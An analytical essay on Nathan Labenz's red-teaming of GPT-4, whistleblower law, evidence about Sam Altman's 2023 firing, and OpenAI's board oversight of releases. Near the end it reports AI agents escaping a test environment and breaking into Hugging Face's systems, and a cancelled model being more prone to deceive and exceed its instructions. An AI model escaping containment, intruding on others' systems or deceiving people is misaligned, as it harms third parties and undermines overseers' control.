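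In 2022 Labenz belonged to that small group. He had permission to make harmful requests, and he lost his place in a private programme for an unreleased model, which a safe harbour for users of public models would not have protected. A safe harbour would have been more useful later, when he was an ordinary customer whose company depended on OpenAI's models and he was sending a fraudulent request to each new version of GPT-4.

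California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what he asked for. It bars developers of models above the same threshold of 10^26 calculations from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, but only if those employees' job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Labenz was an unpaid volunteer from another company, not an employee, so the law would not have covered him. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have extended its whistleblower rules to contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess a model's risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

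Even an employee with Labenz's concerns might have had trouble using SB 53. Unless the developer has broken the law's other rules, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Labenz was worried about a later model, not GPT-4 itself, and an early warning like that could easily fail the requirement that the danger be specific.

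On 12 January 2026, OpenAI published a revised version of its own policy, which it described as protecting employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules (OpenAI, 2026). An outside tester again has only whatever protection the testing agreement contains.

Employees can also lose their jobs if they take information outside the company. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. This is close to the reason Labenz says OpenAI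 gave him four years earlier. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but its list does not include private safety groups or the friends in AI safety whom Labenz consulted before he went to the board.

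## The account as evidence about the firing of Sam Altman

### What Labenz claimed

In the title of his essay, Labenz asks whether he got Altman fired, and he answers at once that he doesn't think so. On the podcast he said that "at most" his escalation might have planted a seed, and that he doubted he was the only person to have raised such a concern. He also wrote that he had no inside information about why the board acted when it did.

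Labenz offered the director who had not tried GPT-4 as an example. He thought of her when he read that Altman was "not consistently candid". In the recording that 80,000 Hours replayed, he said he was sure she would have tried it if anyone had impressed on her how important it was. OpenAI's chief operating officer had just told staff that the firing came from a breakdown of communication between Altman and the board, not from a financial problem. Labenz thought that directors who kept missing important developments might well come to feel shut out.

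In the essay, Labenz also speculated about other causes of the firing. Perhaps the board had caught Altman raising money for other ventures after he told them he wasn't, or giving world leaders a different message from the agreed one. Perhaps Altman had pressed Toner too hard over a research paper, or the preview release of GPT-4 Turbo had finally prompted the board to act. Labenz thought Altman probably hadn't told outright lies.

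### From one director to the firing

The director told Labenz at their meeting that she hadn't used GPT-4. Connecting this to the firing requires assuming that she hadn't used it because nobody had made its importance clear, that this was Altman's failure and amounted to a lack of candour, that other directors were in the same position, and that they had such things in mind when they voted a year later. Labenz has no direct evidence for any of these assumptions.

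The director Labenz spoke to had already seen a demonstration of GPT-4, and it doesn't sound as though anyone was keeping it from her. She may have been short of time, since the outside directors spent about three hours a week on OpenAI, or she may not have been curious. Labenz blames her too, writing that a director who doesn't bother to try GPT-4 when it first becomes available is responsible for that herself. He is confident that she would have tried it if properly briefed, but that is a generous guess about someone he describes speaking to once.

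Altman doesn't appear in Labenz's story of the meeting, and Labenz doesn't know what Altman told the directors about GPT-4. He writes only that if Altman failed to make clear that the model needed attention, the board might have started to doubt his candour. But the OpenAI employee who interviewed Labenz that autumn wasn't sure the model would catch on, and if Altman shared that doubt, he could have undersold it to the board without hiding anything.

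The essay's subtitle overstates the evidence by describing a board that "had not even tried GPT-4" and did not know about its jailbreaks. Labenz had spoken to only one of the nine directors. Three of the others, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were running the company that built the model, and he had no information about the remaining five. On the podcast, he limited his claim to "one instance".

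The director's failure to try the model is less revealing than how she handled Labenz's complaint about the red-team staff. She took it to those same staff and accepted their description of him. Even if nobody misled her, she was relying on the people he had criticized to tell her whether the criticism was fair.

### The dispute over who she was

Labenz has not named the director, and readers on an online forum argued over her identity. One commenter tried to identify her by elimination, ruling out the three executives, then Hoffman and Zilis because they had left the board. The commenter thought Hurd might have left too. This elimination doesn't work because it relies on the board of 2023. Labenz had his meeting in autumn 2022, when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd were all still on the board.

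The same commenter believed that Labenz's friends had recommended someone who did AI safety research, but another reader checked the transcript and found no such description. In the essay, the friends themselves work in AI safety research, and they said only that the board included several serious people committed to developing AI safely. The second reader had concluded the opposite from the story, that a director who hadn't bothered to try GPT-4 probably wasn't very worried about safety. That doesn't follow either, since plenty of people worry about AI without using it much.

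Her identity matters because she may have left the board before the firing. If so, she had no vote on it, and Labenz's warning could have influenced the decision only if she had passed it on to a director who stayed.

### Denials of a safety dispute

When Rob Wiblin released his 80,000 Hours interview with Labenz in December 2023, he warned that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with what journalists had found. He said basically every party insisted that the conflict was not about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy. Emmett Shear had already said, on becoming interim chief executive, that he had checked the board's reasons and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The board had chosen Shear, and he had spoken publicly about his fear of advanced AI, so he had little obvious reason to conceal a safety motive.

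In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of the firing. The firm concluded that the previous board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm was working for the board that took over after Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders largely have to trust the firm's conclusion.

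These statements are strong evidence against the popular version of the story, in which a safety warning led to the firing. They are weaker evidence against Labenz's suggestion, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who tells them too little, even if they don't disagree with him about any product. Wiblin similarly thought it plausible that the board had doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were treating their work with enough seriousness or integrity.

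### Interviews and reporting

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She denied that a technical advance had frightened them.

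That example resembles Labenz's because both concern outside directors who knew too little about OpenAI's models in late 2022. A reasonable reply is that a chief executive might not think to tell the board about a new way of using an existing model. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, had been available to developers since March 2022, and staff reportedly regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. The reply doesn't address another complaint in the same interview, that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Hetzner reported that OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

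Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI gives a more detailed account involving the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that was meant to approve releases of new models and features. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises her account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

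If Hagey is right about the enhancements, Altman told the board something false, though it is unclear whether he knew it was false. The India test was Microsoft's breach, but Altman did not tell the board about it. Both episodes concern safety checks, even though neither was a disagreement over whether GPT-4 was safe enough, so the denials of a "safety dispute" are narrower than they sound.

The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and others. They called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The board had reportedly compiled about 70 pages of such material. According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, Altman assured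 the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but a director who asked for the paperwork found that this was a misrepresentation. This is probably a looser account of the episode in Hagey's book. If so, the two accounts may come from the same people.

### Testimony under oath

Several people involved in the firing testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide why the board fired Altman. But the witnesses were under oath, which makes their testimony stronger evidence than an anonymous interview.

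Toner testified by video that the directors had fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, reported that she said the pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She said one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns. In his essay, Labenz had named Sutskever's motive as one of the biggest open questions. Sutskever partly answered it by confirming that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying".

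Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, or since roughly the time of Labenz's meeting. The timing is not evidence of a connection, because Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and didn't need to learn about GPT-4 from a volunteer tester.

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman made a false statement to her, not to the board. She said he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "no".

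The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of that model and had wrongly cited the legal department, according to the website SarkariForms. She also spoke of a "culture of lying". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, a governance expert, testified that no board could accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra explained that he was assuming for the sake of argument that Molo's claims were true.

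Of these witnesses, only Murati and Altman took part in the conversation. McCauley could have learned of it from Murati or from Sutskever's memos, which include the same story. According to Gizmodo, Murati checked with the company's general counsel, who said he was "confused where sam got that impression". That reply would be good independent support, but the public learned of it through a memo by someone who wanted Altman gone.

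Altman rejected the general charge, telling the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Under cross-examination he said he was sure he had not told the truth at times in his life, and when Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he replied that he had heard people say so, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor. Neither Altman nor the company appears to have publicly explained what he told the directors about the enhancements, or why he didn't tell them about India.

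Neither Labenz nor a warning from any other tester appears in the published summaries of Hagey's excerpt and the New Yorker investigation, in Hetzner's article on Toner's interview, or in the trial reports by Dupré and by Ortutay and O'Brien. Short articles omit a lot, and a small episode could be somewhere in the board's 70 pages. But Toner has explained the firing at length in public and under oath, and she would have had good reason to mention a tester's warning if it had strongly influenced the directors.

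The later evidence makes Labenz's general picture of a poorly informed board more believable, but it doesn't show that Altman was to blame for one director not having tried GPT-4 in autumn 2022. Labenz's passing guess about GPT-4 Turbo is closer to the sworn testimony than the meeting is, although no witness is reported to have said that the model finally prompted the firing.

### How the board oversees releases now

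OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board. The committee gained much stronger formal powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It belongs to the nonprofit, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) includes these terms among the commitments. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California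 Department of Justice, 2025) also contains this rule.

The nonprofit also has a right of access to the company's models and employees, but this helps only if directors use it. The director Labenz met in 2022 could say only that she was confident of getting access if she wanted it.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff.

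In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier warning signs. This is an old problem for directors who know only what the company passes on.

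In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop RLHF and founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

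Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but objected to a private company making it alone. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the choice as its own, so the episode is not clear evidence that the committee used its power to halt a release.

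Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the end of September, wrote to the committee the following week. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. This is their side of a disputed case. They could at least address a body with formal power over releases, though only after losing their jobs. The commitments that Delaware published do not include a channel for outside testers to reach the committee.
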